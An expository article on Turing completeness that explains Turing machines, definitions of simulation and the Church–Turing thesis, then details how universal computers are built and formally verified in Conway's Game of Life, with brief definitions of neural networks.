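# What Turing completeness in cellular automata and neural networks does and does not show about what a system can do

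## What does it mean to call a system Turing complete?

A system is Turing complete, or computationally universal, if it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting state and as much memory and time as it needs. Almost every programming language is Turing complete by design. Some systems that nobody designed as computers are too, including the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on), the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering, and several kinds of neural network. Here, "any computation" means any that could be done by an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936.

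### The Turing machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled the device on a person working out a number with pencil and paper. (The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", is the problem of finding a mechanical method that tells whether a given statement of logic is provable. Turing showed that no such method exists.) Human memory is limited, so the machine has only a finite number of internal states. Its paper is an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes on that square, whether it then moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

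The list of these instructions is the machine's rule table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* writes the table as a function from pairs (state, symbol) to triples (symbol, direction, state), with finitely many states and symbols. Most modern versions add a halting state, in which the machine stops. Turing's own machines didn't need one because they were designed to print the digits of a number forever.

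Three rules are enough to turn every 0 in a string of bits into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The machine has one working state, q, and starts on the leftmost bit:

- In state q, reading 0: write 1, move right, stay in q.
- In state q, reading 1: write 0, move right, stay in q.
- In state q, reading a blank: leave it blank, move right, halt.

On the input 101 it runs as follows, with the scanned square in bold and B for a blank.

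| Step | Tape | State | What the machine does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** 0 1 B B | q | writes 0, moves right |
| 1 | 0 **0** 1 B B | q | writes 1, moves right |
| 2 | 0 1 **1** B B | q | writes 0, moves right |
| 3 | 0 1 0 **B** B | q | moves right, halts |
| 4 | 0 1 0 B **B** | halt | nothing |

Three bits take four steps, and a million bits would take a million and one steps. The rule table stays the same size, and only the tape in use gets longer.

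What a machine computes also depends on how people read the tape. In the encyclopedia's addition example, a block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so the sum 3 + 4 starts as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, changes the zero to a one and erases one more from the left. This leaves eight ones, which stand for 7. If a block of n ones stood for n instead, the same steps would turn 4 and 5 into 8.

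### The universal machine

The bit inverter does only one job, and a different job needs a different rule table. Turing removed that need by describing "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". Its tape holds, as text, the rule table of whichever machine it is to imitate.

Turing's code for this writes state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C. The blank is symbol 0, the digit 0 is symbol 1, and the digit 1 is symbol 2. If q is state 1, the inverter's first rule becomes DADCDCCRDA, which means that when the machine is in state 1 and reads the digit 0, it writes the digit 1, moves right (R), and goes to state 1. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit, which turns that rule into the number 3132322531 and a whole rule table into one long number.

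The universal machine's tape holds the description of the machine to simulate in one region and a running record of that machine's configurations in another. A configuration is the machine's tape contents, head position and state at one moment. The universal machine reads the state and scanned symbol in the latest configuration and compares them with the start of each rule in the description until it finds a match. It marks what that rule prescribes, copies out the next configuration at the end of the record, and starts again. These steps consist of finding, comparing, copying and erasing strings of symbols, and Turing built each of those operations out of small rule tables.

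To prove a system Turing complete, it is therefore enough to show that it can simulate one universal Turing machine. A universal machine can simulate any Turing machine whose description is included in its input, so a system that simulates the universal machine can do the same. It is also enough to show that the system can simulate any other system already proved universal.

### Simulation

A grid of cells has no tape and no head, so it takes some care to say what it means for the grid to simulate a machine that has both. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, split the notion into parts. An encoder E translates a configuration s of the Turing machine into a state of the other system. The system then follows its own rule f for some number of steps τ, which is the slowdown. A decoder D translates the resulting state back into a configuration. If T(s) is the configuration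 that the Turing machine reaches from s in one step, and exactly one state of the system stands for each configuration, the simulation is correct when

D(f^τ(E(s))) = T(s)

for every s. Encoding, running and decoding must give the same answer as letting the machine take its step.

At step 0, the inverter has 101 on the tape and its head on the first bit. To simulate it in the Game of Life, the encoder represents this configuration as a pattern of live cells. After τ updates of the grid, the decoder must recover 001 with the head on the second bit, and after another τ updates, 011 with the head on the third. The encoder and decoder are fixed in advance and must be computationally simple, since otherwise they could do the computing themselves.

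The same scheme applies to ordinary hardware. In an example from *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), the user encodes the binary numbers 01 and 10 as voltages in a circuit, lets the circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. Without the agreed translation between numbers and voltages, the circuit would still carry currents but would not compute a sum.

The definition also needs a signal that the computation has finished. A Turing machine enters a halting state, but the Game of Life has no such state and keeps updating. People usually solve this by choosing a condition in advance, such as a certain pattern appearing at a certain place. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines Turing completeness entirely by a condition of this kind. Under its definition, a system is Turing complete if, for some universal machine, each initial configuration corresponds to a starting point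 and a target region, and the machine halts if and only if the system's path from that point enters that region. The system doesn't have to reproduce the machine's intermediate steps. This definition still covers every yes-or-no question with a computable answer, because one can build a machine that halts if the answer is yes and loops forever if it is no.

Researchers do not all use the same definition. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel noted that most proposals imitate the Turing machine by choosing a starting point and checking whether its path reaches a halting set. They also noted that variants of this approach count different classes of systems as universal, and they found no consensus on what universality means for cellular automata. A claim that an automaton is universal is therefore incomplete without the encoding, the decoding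 and the halting signal.

### What is computable, and at what cost

Simulating Turing machines counts as being able to compute anything because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that whenever a function has an effective method, some Turing machine computes it. The thesis is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent position in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if carried out without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow the instructions without insight or ingenuity.

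The Church-Turing thesis is a thesis and not a theorem because "effective method" is an informal notion. The evidence for it is still strong. Church's definitions don't refer to machines, but they cover exactly the same functions as Turing's. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis had to be an appeal to intuition, but the philosopher Saul Kripke and others have since argued that a proof is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this because such a proof would have to establish with mathematical certainty that Turing's account of human calculation is correct, which nobody has done.

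The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. It does not imply that no machine could compute more than a Turing machine, or that a Turing machine could simulate a brain, though people often read it that way. Whether those claims are true of actual machines and brains depends on the laws of physics. Calling a system Turing complete means that it can calculate anything a person could calculate by rote, if it is given the right program and unlimited time and memory.

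The Church–Turing thesis also doesn't limit how much time or memory a computation takes. One effective method for checking whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case is to write out its truth table. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need about 10^30. The method still counts as effective at a hundred variables, even though nobody will ever finish the table. The extended Church–Turing thesis does address efficiency. In one version, if any device computes a function in time T(n) on inputs of size n, a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)^k for some fixed k. This is a hypothesis about the physical world, and quantum computers may refute it.

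The other idealisation is unlimited memory. A computer with N bits of memory, counting every register and disk, has 2^N possible states. Without outside input, it must within 2^N steps either halt or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Strictly speaking, then, no physical computer is Turing complete. People who call a laptop Turing complete mean that the same instructions could carry out any computation if someone kept adding memory. The idealisation is harmless for most everyday purposes because 2^N is so large that a laptop wears out long before it has to repeat itself.

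### Two cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once. The same rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines an automaton by its grid, its finite set of states, the neighbourhood of each cell and its update rule.

The British mathematician John Conway devised the best-known example, the Game of Life, which first appeared in print in 1970. It uses an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, and a cell's neighbours are the eight cells around it. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

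In a horizontal row of three live cells, for example, the middle cell survives because it has two live neighbours, and the end cells die because they have only one each. The empty squares directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so both become live. The row has turned into a column, and one step later it is a row again.

Rule 110 is simpler still. Its cells lie in a single line, each is 0 or 1, and each looks only at itself and the cell on either side:

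| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, equals 110 in decimal, which gives the rule its name. There are 256 rules of this form, one for each way of filling in that row. Under Rule 110, a single 1 on a line of zeros grows to the left, becoming 11, 111, 1101 and then 11111, after which the pattern becomes irregular.

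Life and Rule 110 are both universal. Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy published the argument for Life in 1982, and Matthew Cook published a proof for Rule 110 in 2004. Cook's result is called weak universality because his construction needs an infinite repeating background on either side of the working pattern, instead of a line of zeros. His simulation was also exponentially slower than the Turing machine it imitated, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown. Neither rule is stated in terms of numbers, programs or answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computation in such systems as "pretty much 'in the eye of the beholder'", and the encoder and decoder make the beholder's reading precise.

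### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In ordinary practice, the weights come from training rather than being written by hand. The usual training method is gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

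A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the old one and the next item. The weights stay the same from step to step, like a rule table, so the hidden state has to serve as the memory. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses an operation called attention to combine information from all the tokens so far, then produces a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the limited number of tokens the model can read at once. Chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back before it answers, so the text serves partly as memory, like a Turing machine's tape. Since the window is finite,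 a claim that transformers are Turing complete may concern one fixed system or a scaling family of models whose window or numerical precision grows with the task.

The expressivity of a network is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Learnability is whether a training procedure does find a correct setting with a feasible amount of data and computation.

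How far, then, may one reason from "this system can compute anything computable" to "this system can learn or reason"?

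## How is a computer built inside the Game of Life?

A computer in the Game of Life is a starting pattern in which different groups of live cells act as wires, logic gates and memory. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy described these parts in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982) and argued that a machine made of them could have unlimited storage, but they did not lay out a complete pattern. After other enthusiasts had found better parts, Paul Rendell laid out a complete pattern in 2000 and Paul Chapman laid out another in 2002.

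### Gliders as signals

Most of these machines send signals as gliders. A glider has five live cells (O is live, a dot is dead):

```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

A generation is one update of the whole grid. After four generations, the glider has the same shape but is one cell lower and one cell further right, so it travels diagonally. Some larger patterns, called spaceships, travel along a row or column at one cell every two generations.

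A machine also needs a steady supply of gliders. In November 1970, a month after Life appeared in print, the programmer Bill Gosper found a pattern that repeats every 30 generations and releases one glider each time. He won a $50 prize for this glider gun because it showed that a finite pattern can grow without limit. The gun's regular timing also lets builders divide the stream of gliders into slots of 30 generations. A glider in a slot stands for 1 and a missing glider for 0, so the stream carries a sequence of bits. Streams of spaceships can carry bits in the same way.

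The last two basic parts are stationary patterns. A block is a square of four live cells that never changes if nothing hits it. An eater is a seven-cell pattern that destroys a glider running into it and then recovers its shape, so builders put eaters at the ends of glider streams they no longer need.

### Logic from collisions

When two gliders meet at right angles with suitable spacing, both vanish. Suppose stream A crosses stream B so that gliders in the same time slot meet. A glider in A gets past only if B has a gap in that slot, so beyond the crossing, stream A carries "A and not B". Likewise, stream B carries "B and not A".

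A NOT gate uses the unbroken stream from a gun as input A. The stream's bits are all 1, so "A and not B" equals "not B".

An AND gate takes one glider gun and two crossings. In Conway's version, which Rendell (2014) describes in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, the gun's stream G crosses stream A and then stream B. After crossing A, G carries "not A", with gaps only where A had gliders. B's gliders survive the second crossing only where they meet those gaps, so B comes out carrying "A and B".

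| A | B | G after crossing A (not A) | B after crossing G (A and B) | G after crossing B (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 only when both inputs are 0, so passing that stream through a NOT gate gives "A or B". Kun (2011) notes in *Additional Patterns* that a builder can make any logical function from AND, OR and NOT gates.

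A single crossing of three glider streams can compare two bits. Rendell sends the two bits' streams at each other head-on, and a gun's stream passes through the point where they meet. If both bits are 1, their gliders destroy each other in a gap between the gun's gliders. If both are 0, nothing happens. If only one is 1, its glider destroys one of the gun's gliders. The gun's stream therefore comes out with a glider wherever the two bits agree.

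### Crossings and timing

Some signals in a Life computer have to cross the paths of other signals to reach their gates. Wires in an electronic circuit can cross without touching, but two crossing streams of gliders act as a gate. Streams with a glider every 30 generations can't pass through each other without collisions. Removing every second glider leaves gaps long enough for the other stream to pass through. Conway thinned his streams with the kickback reaction, a collision in which one glider vanishes and the other turns back the way it came. *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* describes a more recent programmable machine that uses beams with a period of 60 generations for the same reason.

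When two gliders meet at right angles, their exact offset determines whether both vanish, one turns back (the kickback reaction), or they leave behind a block or an eater. The inputs to a gate must therefore arrive in the same slot and line up to the exact cell and generation. A signal that has travelled ten cells further along a diagonal arrives 40 generations late, so the builder must delay the other signal to match, for example by bouncing it off a reflector. Moving the reflector back by one cell lengthens the path by one cell in each direction, which adds eight generations.

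That leaves delays of one to seven generations. Rendell produced these with the fanout, a pattern he had found that turns one stream of gliders into two. It works in eight slightly different arrangements, and the relative timing of the two outputs shifts by one generation from each arrangement to the next. This let him send a signal around a closed loop and have it return in step with the rest of the machine.

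### Storing a number as a distance

A closed loop can serve as memory. A glider takes 240 generations to go round Rendell's smallest loop, so the loop has room for eight gliders, or eight bits. But a machine built only from gates and loops has a fixed amount of memory. In Carlini's *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life*, for example, the processor has sixteen registers of four bits each, 64 bits in all. A builder could add more registers before starting, but no fixed number would be enough for every computation.

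Conway's design stores numbers in the empty grid around the machine. A block sits on a diagonal, and its distance from a base position represents a number. One group of gliders pushes the block outwards, which adds 1, and another pulls it inwards, which subtracts 1. Because the grid is infinite, a finite starting pattern can store numbers as large as the computation requires.

According to the Life Lexicon's *Sliding block memory*, Conway needed thirty gliders to push the block out three diagonal cells and two gliders to pull it back the same distance. Dean Hickerson later pushed the block one cell with three gliders and pulled it one cell with two. Rendell dates Hickerson's working memory to 1990.

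The machine must also detect when the number is zero. In Hickerson's design, an extra glider crosses the block's track during each subtraction. If the block has just reached zero, the glider is destroyed. Otherwise, it comes out on the far side. The glider's presence or absence is another bit, which the machine's gates can use to select the next operation.

### From counters to a Turing machine

A sliding block together with its guns makes a counter, which can hold any whole number but allows only three operations: add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. A counter machine, or register machine, has a few counters and a finite list of instructions. This program adds the contents of counter x to counter y:

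1. If x is zero, go to 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from x and go to 2.
2. Add 1 to y and go to 1.
3. Halt.

The program is finite, so a circuit of gates can carry it out. The remaining question is whether counters can replace a Turing machine's tape.

They can if the tape uses only the symbols 0 and 1, which is enough for any Turing machine because several squares can encode one symbol from a larger alphabet. Read the squares to the left of the head as a binary number m, with the nearest square as the units digit. Read the squares to the right as a number n in the same way. Suppose the tape is

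… 0 1 1 **0** 1 0 1 0 …

with the head on the bold square. The squares to the left, starting from the head, are 1 and 1, so m = 1 + 2 = 3. The squares to the right are 1, 0 and 1, so n = 1 + 4 = 5. Now the machine writes a 1 and moves right. The written digit joins the left side and every other digit there moves one place further away, so m becomes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The right side loses its nearest digit, so n becomes 5 ÷ 2 = 2 with remainder 1. The remainder is the symbol now under the head.

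Each move of the head therefore doubles one number and halves the other. To double m, the control circuit repeatedly subtracts 1 from m and adds 2 to a spare counter. To halve n, it subtracts 2 from n for every 1 it adds to the spare. The tape thus needs three counters, one for m, one for n and the spare.

### Why two counters suffice

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky showed that even two counters are enough, because one counter can hold several numbers at once. Two registers a and b, for instance, become the single number

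N = 2^a × 3^b.

One counter holds the number N = 2^a × 3^b. If a = 2 and b = 1, then N = 4 × 3 = 12. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so N determines both a and b. The other counter starts at zero and serves as working space.

To add 1 to a, the control doubles N. It repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second until the first reaches zero. The second then holds 24, and the control moves this back to the first counter one unit at a time. Since 24 = 2^3 × 3^1, a has gone from 2 to 3 and b hasn't changed.

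To test whether b is zero, the control checks whether N is divisible by 3. It takes units from the first counter in threes and adds 1 to the second counter for each complete three. Starting from 24, the first counter runs out after exactly eight threes, so b is not zero. The second counter now holds 8 = 2^3 × 3^0, which is the packed number with b reduced by 1. If the instruction is to subtract 1 from b, the control moves the 8 back to the first counter. If the instruction is only to test b, the control triples the 8 to restore 24.

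If the first counter starts at 8, by contrast, it runs out partway through the third subtraction of 3. The remainder is 2, so 8 is not divisible by 3 and b is zero. The control then restores the first counter to 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. It needs no extra counter for the remainder, because the instruction at which the first counter ran out already determines the remainder.

A third register c adds a factor of 5^c, a fourth register d adds a factor of 7^d, and so on. Two counters can therefore hold m, n and the spare counter. Two sliding blocks with a suitable finite control can simulate any Turing machine, including a universal one, which makes Life universal.

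Conway suggested that the computer could signal that it had halted by using its own gliders to destroy itself. An empty grid could then stand for the answer "yes".

### What the packing costs

Packing makes the computation extremely slow. Doubling N takes N subtractions and 2N additions, and moving the result back takes another 2N subtractions and 2N additions. The total is about 7N instructions. If a is 100, then N is at least 2^100, or about 10^30, and adding 1 to a takes almost 10^31 instructions.

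The registers also grow quickly because they hold stretches of tape as binary numbers. Ten squares filled with ones make a register equal to 1,023, and packing that register as a power of 2 gives 2^1023, or about 10^308. Adding an eleventh 1 gives a packed number larger than the square of that. Three unpacked counters hold much smaller numbers, but the machine still has to count through values that double with each extra square.

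None of this affects the proof of universality, but it matters to anyone who wants to run the machine. In *Xlife pattern*, a message posted in January 1991, Callahan called Conway's proof "very elegant" but objected that a two-counter machine does not preserve polynomial time. If the number of steps a task takes on a Turing machine grows as a fixed power of the input length, the same task can take exponentially many steps on the counters.

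Callahan therefore built a different kind of memory, a loop of spaceships that the control can lengthen. The control writes symbols into an outgoing stream. At a distant eater, the outgoing ships knock holes in a stream coming the other way, and the holes carry the symbols back. To enlarge the memory, the control sends out a ship that destroys the nearest eater, so the symbols travel on to the next one. A convoy moving away from the machine keeps laying new eaters. Callahan had built only the memory, without a universal machine to use it.

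### The complete machines

The sizes and speeds in this table come from Rendell's thesis.

| Machine | Width and height in cells | Generations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rendell's Turing machine (2000) | 1,700 × 1,600 | 11,040 |
| Chapman's universal register machine (2002) | 3,800 × 18,860 | about 20,800 |
| Rendell's universal Turing machine (2010) | 12,690 × 12,652 | 18,960 |
| Rendell's universal machine with a growing tape (2011) | about 100,000 × 100,000 | 23,040 |

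Chapman's machine follows Conway's plan most closely. It has twelve of Hickerson's counters in a line along the top, and below them each of its 87 instructions has its own row of patterns. A spaceship entering a row from the left starts that instruction. A splitter turns it into two spaceships, one that operates a counter and one that goes back to select the next instruction. When the instruction is a subtraction, the returning spaceship arms two latches, one for each possible next instruction. The counter then sends out a spaceship on one of two paths, depending on whether it held zero. That spaceship triggers the latch for the correct instruction and resets the other.

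The 87 instructions form a program that can simulate any counter machine. Five of the counters hold the description of the machine to simulate, and each stores a list as a single number. If 2 stands for subtract, 1 for add and 0 for halt, the three instructions of the addition program above become 2^2 × 3^1 × 5^0 = 12. The whole pattern starts with 240,000 live cells. It executes 1,560 instructions over 32.5 million generations to compute 1 + 1.

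Rendell had chosen to build a Turing machine directly, and his thesis gives two reasons for preferring this to a counter machine. A Turing machine is easier for people to follow, because a counter machine needs elaborate encoding and decoding, and its universality depends on the further argument that counters can imitate a tape. A Turing machine is also faster, since Chapman's packed lists make the running time exponential. For comparison, Rendell also built a counter machine that simulates Turing machines. Its test program fills the three zeros between two ones, which takes 194 million generations. The answer appears as a block at distance 31, and the reader must convert 31 to binary to get the five ones on the tape, whereas a direct Turing machine shows the symbols in order.

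Rendell's 2000 machine has three states and three symbols, so its rule table has nine entries. He stored them in a three-by-three array of glider loops, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. Each loop holds eight bits: one for the direction of the move, three for the symbol to write and four for the next state. To look up a rule, the machine sends one spaceship along the row for the current state and another up the column for the scanned symbol. They collide beside the matching loop, and the debris opens a gate that lets out a copy of the loop's eight bits.

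The tape consists of two stacks, one for each side of the head. Items enter and leave a stack only at one end. In each step, the machine pushes the written symbol onto one stack and takes the next symbol from the other, as if the tape were sliding past the head. Within a stack, gliders bounce back and forth between two streams by the kickback reaction, and the pattern of trapped gliders represents the symbol.

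Timing tightly constrains the spacing of these streams. The round trip of a trapped glider must be a multiple of 30 generations, to match the streams, and of 4, to match the glider's own cycle. The smallest such number, 60, would put the streams 7.5 cells apart, which a grid does not allow. The next, 120, puts them 15 cells apart.

The pattern starts with 36,500 live cells. Its program doubles a string of ones, turning 11 into 1111 in 15 steps, which take 165,600 generations. When the rule table outputs all zeros, the circuit that starts the next step receives no signal and the machine halts.

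The machine of 2000 was not universal, because it ran one small program on a short tape. For the 2010 version, Rendell enlarged the array to hold a universal machine, which has 13 states and eight symbols according to *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*. Its tape holds the simulated machine's tape and, to the right of that, that machine's rules. One rule is 101C11. The first two digits mean "write 1, move left". The digits on either side of the C give the position of the next rule, which is one place to the right in the list if the simulated head now reads 0 and two places to the right if it reads 1. The program for multiplying 4 by 4 takes 443 steps on its own and 57,108 on the universal machine. The universal machine's run takes just over a billion generations, which Rendell's laptop simulated in 21 minutes.

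The 2010 tape was still finite, with stacks 72 cells long. An infinite row of ready-made stack cells on each side would remove the limit, but the machine would then be only weakly universal. Chapman's machine avoids this because its blocks move through empty space.

Rendell's 2011 version of the pattern builds its own tape, which is stored in two stacks. Convoys of rakes, which are moving patterns that release gliders, travel outwards along both sides of each stack. Their gliders collide at the end of the stack and build a new cell there. The first collisions produce blocks, eaters and other stationary patterns. Later gliders turn some of these into working guns and reflectors, and the last two remove the eaters that separate the new cell from the rest of the stack. Rendell designed the sequence by working backwards from a finished cell to empty space.

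The tape always grows faster than the computation can use it. Each stack grows diagonally by one grid cell every eight generations, and a stack cell spans 90 grid cells along the diagonal, so a new stack cell is ready every 720 generations. The machine needs at most one new stack cell per step, and a step takes 23,040 generations. The convoys never stop, even if the program needs no more tape. The pattern starts with 692,000 live cells and takes 141 million generations to double a string of three symbols. By then it has 971 million live cells, about two thirds of them in gliders.

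## How is such a construction checked?

A builder can run a Life computer on sample inputs and see whether the answers are right. The builder can go further by writing an argument that explains why the parts work together on every input. The strictest check is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer program verifies each step.

### Running the pattern

A simulator that updated every cell one by one would need more than 10^18 updates to run the test program on Rendell's machine with a growing tape, but Rendell's laptop finished the run in 69 seconds.

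The software was Golly, a free simulator written mainly by Andrew Trevorrow and Tom Rokicki. It runs such patterns quickly because it uses HashLife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984). HashLife divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two and builds each square from four smaller ones. Identical squares share one record in memory, so an empty grid 2^32 cells wide needs only 33 records, one for each size of square.

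HashLife also stores each square's future. Influence travels at most one cell per generation, so a 4 × 4 square determines what its central 2 × 2 square will be one generation later, whatever lies outside. An 8 × 8 square determines its central 4 × 4 square two generations later, and a 256 × 256 square determines its central 128 × 128 square 64 generations later. The program works out the 4 × 4 squares directly from Life's rule. For a larger square, it combines the results of nine overlapping smaller squares to get halfway, then regroups those into four squares and advances them the rest of the way. If the same square turns up again, at any place or time, the program looks up the stored result.

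All of this is exact, and it greatly reduces the computation needed for repetitive patterns. In the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Rokicki reported running a pattern called the breeder for a trillion generations in less than a second, by which time it had more than 10^21 live cells. Less suitable patterns still run slowly. Rendell also tried tape-building convoys that travel diagonally, and estimated that the same test program would take 21 days with one design and 71 days with another.

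Tests can expose a faulty design with a single wrong answer, but no finite set of tests can prove universality, which is a claim about infinitely many programs and inputs with no limit on running time. Long runs can mislead even about one pattern. According to a contributor to Elithrion's forum thread *Stable Life?*, some of Gosper's patterns seemed to produce ever more complex interactions, then settled into predictable behaviour after billions or trillions of generations. The thread also includes a pattern by Dean Hickerson that lets a spaceship escape around generation 720n + 420 exactly when 6n − 1 and 6n + 1 are both prime. Whether the spaceships ever stop depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, which no run can settle.

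Finite runs can still prove a claim that covers finitely many cases and steps. Life is deterministic, so a builder who tries all four combinations of input bits on an isolated gate, with the timing fixed, has proved what the gate does in those four cases. The builder must still show that the gate does the same inside the machine, for as long as the machine runs.

### Arguing by hand

The usual argument is an induction. If the pattern correctly represents a Turing machine's configuration at the start of a step, and its parts work as intended, it will correctly represent the next configuration by the end of the step. The difficulty is deciding how much detail is needed to show that the parts work as intended.

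Mathematicians disagree about how to check such a construction. Neary and Woods published very small Turing machines that imitate Rule 110 and so are weakly universal. They gave an example run, called it "sufficiently general", and left out a full proof of correctness because it might be tedious. In *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2, 5) Turing machine really universal?*, posted to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Hughes (2012) objected that an example on Rule 110's plain repeating background does not cover the starting patterns that encode a program. Matthew Cook, who had proved Rule 110 universal, disagreed. He replied that those patterns consist of gliders moving through the same background, so the machine can turn round in the stretches between them as it does in the example.

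Hughes was "100% convinced" that the machines were universal. He wanted a chain of lemmas, each small enough for a student to check, but thought writing it would bring too little credit for the work. Running the construction can't replace such a proof. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram noted that the starting patterns for Rule 110 soon become too large for any existing computer, and he hoped for a proof that a computer could check completely.

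### A verified circuit

Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, produced a proof of that kind for a circuit in the Game of Life. They used HOL4, a proof assistant in which a person writes definitions and theorems in a formal language and guides the proofs, and the program checks every inference. To their knowledge, nobody had verified a construction in a cellular automaton this way before. The work is about 9,500 lines long.

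Myreen and Carneiro's circuit simulates Life inside Life. Its basic unit is a mega-cell, a large pattern that acts as one ordinary cell, and copies of it cover the infinite grid. Each mega-cell consists of 21 × 21 tiles, and each tile covers 150 × 150 cells, for a total of 3,150 × 3,150 cells. That is nearly ten million cells, too many to check as a single object, so Myreen and Carneiro first proved that they could check small pieces separately.

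The starting point is a lemma about patterns that are far enough apart. A pattern's area of influence, infl(S), consists of its live cells and all their neighbours. The lemma states that

if infl(S) and infl(S′) do not overlap, then step(S ∪ S′) = step(S) ∪ step(S′),

where "step" advances the grid by one generation. In other words, the two patterns evolve for the next generation as if each were alone. This holds because no cell can have live neighbours from both. If the areas did overlap, a dead cell might touch two live cells of one pattern and one of the other, and come alive although neither pattern would have caused a birth by itself. The lemma covers only one generation, since a moving pattern may be closer by the next.

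Gates have to exchange signals, so Myreen and Carneiro defined a modified step for studying one gate in isolation. At set times, it inserts a spaceship at an input port, or leaves the port empty if the incoming bit is 0. At the output port, it checks that the expected signal has appeared and then deletes it. At every generation, it also requires the live cells to stay clear of the boundary of the gate's area. When two gates stand side by side, the spaceship deleted from one is exactly the spaceship inserted into the other, so the two edits cancel and leave an ordinary step of Life.

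### Gates, delays and a clock

The gates follow Carlini's designs. One tick is 60 generations, the spacing of the spaceships in a signal. For the AND gate, with input a entering from the left and input b from below, the theorem gives the output at tick t as

out(t) = a(t − 5) and b(t − 6).

The output at tick 10 thus depends on the value of a that arrived at tick 5 and the value of b that arrived at tick 4. The output is 0 until the inputs have had time to get through. The five-tick delay is the time a spaceship needs to cross an empty 150-cell tile, which is 300 generations at one cell every two generations.

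This theorem covers input streams of any length, although HOL4 simulates the gate for only one tick. Each cell in the simulation holds a logical formula instead of a fixed live or dead state. For instance, a cell might be live exactly when the bit that entered at input a three ticks ago was 1. Myreen and Carneiro first found a state in which such formulas fill the whole gate. HOL4 then advances that state by 60 generations and checks that the result is identical except that every bit is one tick older. The gate will therefore behave the same way on every later tick, which no number of ordinary test runs could prove.

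A composition theorem joins verified gates whose areas do not overlap and whose ports match. An empty tile used as a wire adds a delay of five ticks, so an AND gate followed by a wire outputs the conjunction of a(t − 10) and b(t − 11). HOL4 derives this from the two separate specifications without simulating the gate again. Tiling the grid requires another version of the theorem, which joins infinitely many gates at once.

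Delays cause trouble when one signal reaches a gate by two routes. If the routes take five and six ticks, the gate briefly receives an old value on one input and a new value on the other. For most wires, Myreen and Carneiro therefore proved only that the value is correct after a certain number of ticks, and allowed it to be anything before then.

The mega-cell needs a clock so that it doesn't use these early values. Its memory is a latch, a small loop of gates that stores whether the simulated cell is live. The latch sends this bit to the eight neighbouring mega-cells and receives theirs in return. Adders count the live neighbours, and further gates work out the next state. Meanwhile a train of spaceships travels slowly around the edge of the mega-cell. This clock signal is 1 for 22 ticks and 0 for the remaining 564 of each cycle, and the latch follows the rule

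latch = (next state and clock) or (stored state and not clock).

While the clock is 0, the latch keeps its old bit. When the pulse arrives, the calculation has finished and the latch takes the new bit. A stray value at this point would be stored as if it were correct, so the proof tracks the clock and latch signals exactly. Finally, HOL4 checks that the gates compute Life's rule for all 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of states of a cell and its eight neighbours.

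### What the theorem covers

The final theorem holds for every Life state S and every number of generations n:

step^n(S) = read(step^(35,160n)(build(S))).

This has the same form as Cotler and Rezchikov's definition of simulation. The encoder, "build", replaces each cell of S with one of two versions of the mega-cell, which differ only in the latch's starting state. The slowdown is 586 ticks of 60 generations, or 35,160 generations per simulated generation. The decoder, "read", reads one particular cell in each mega-cell. Together they give a verified translation from any Life state to a larger one that simulates it.

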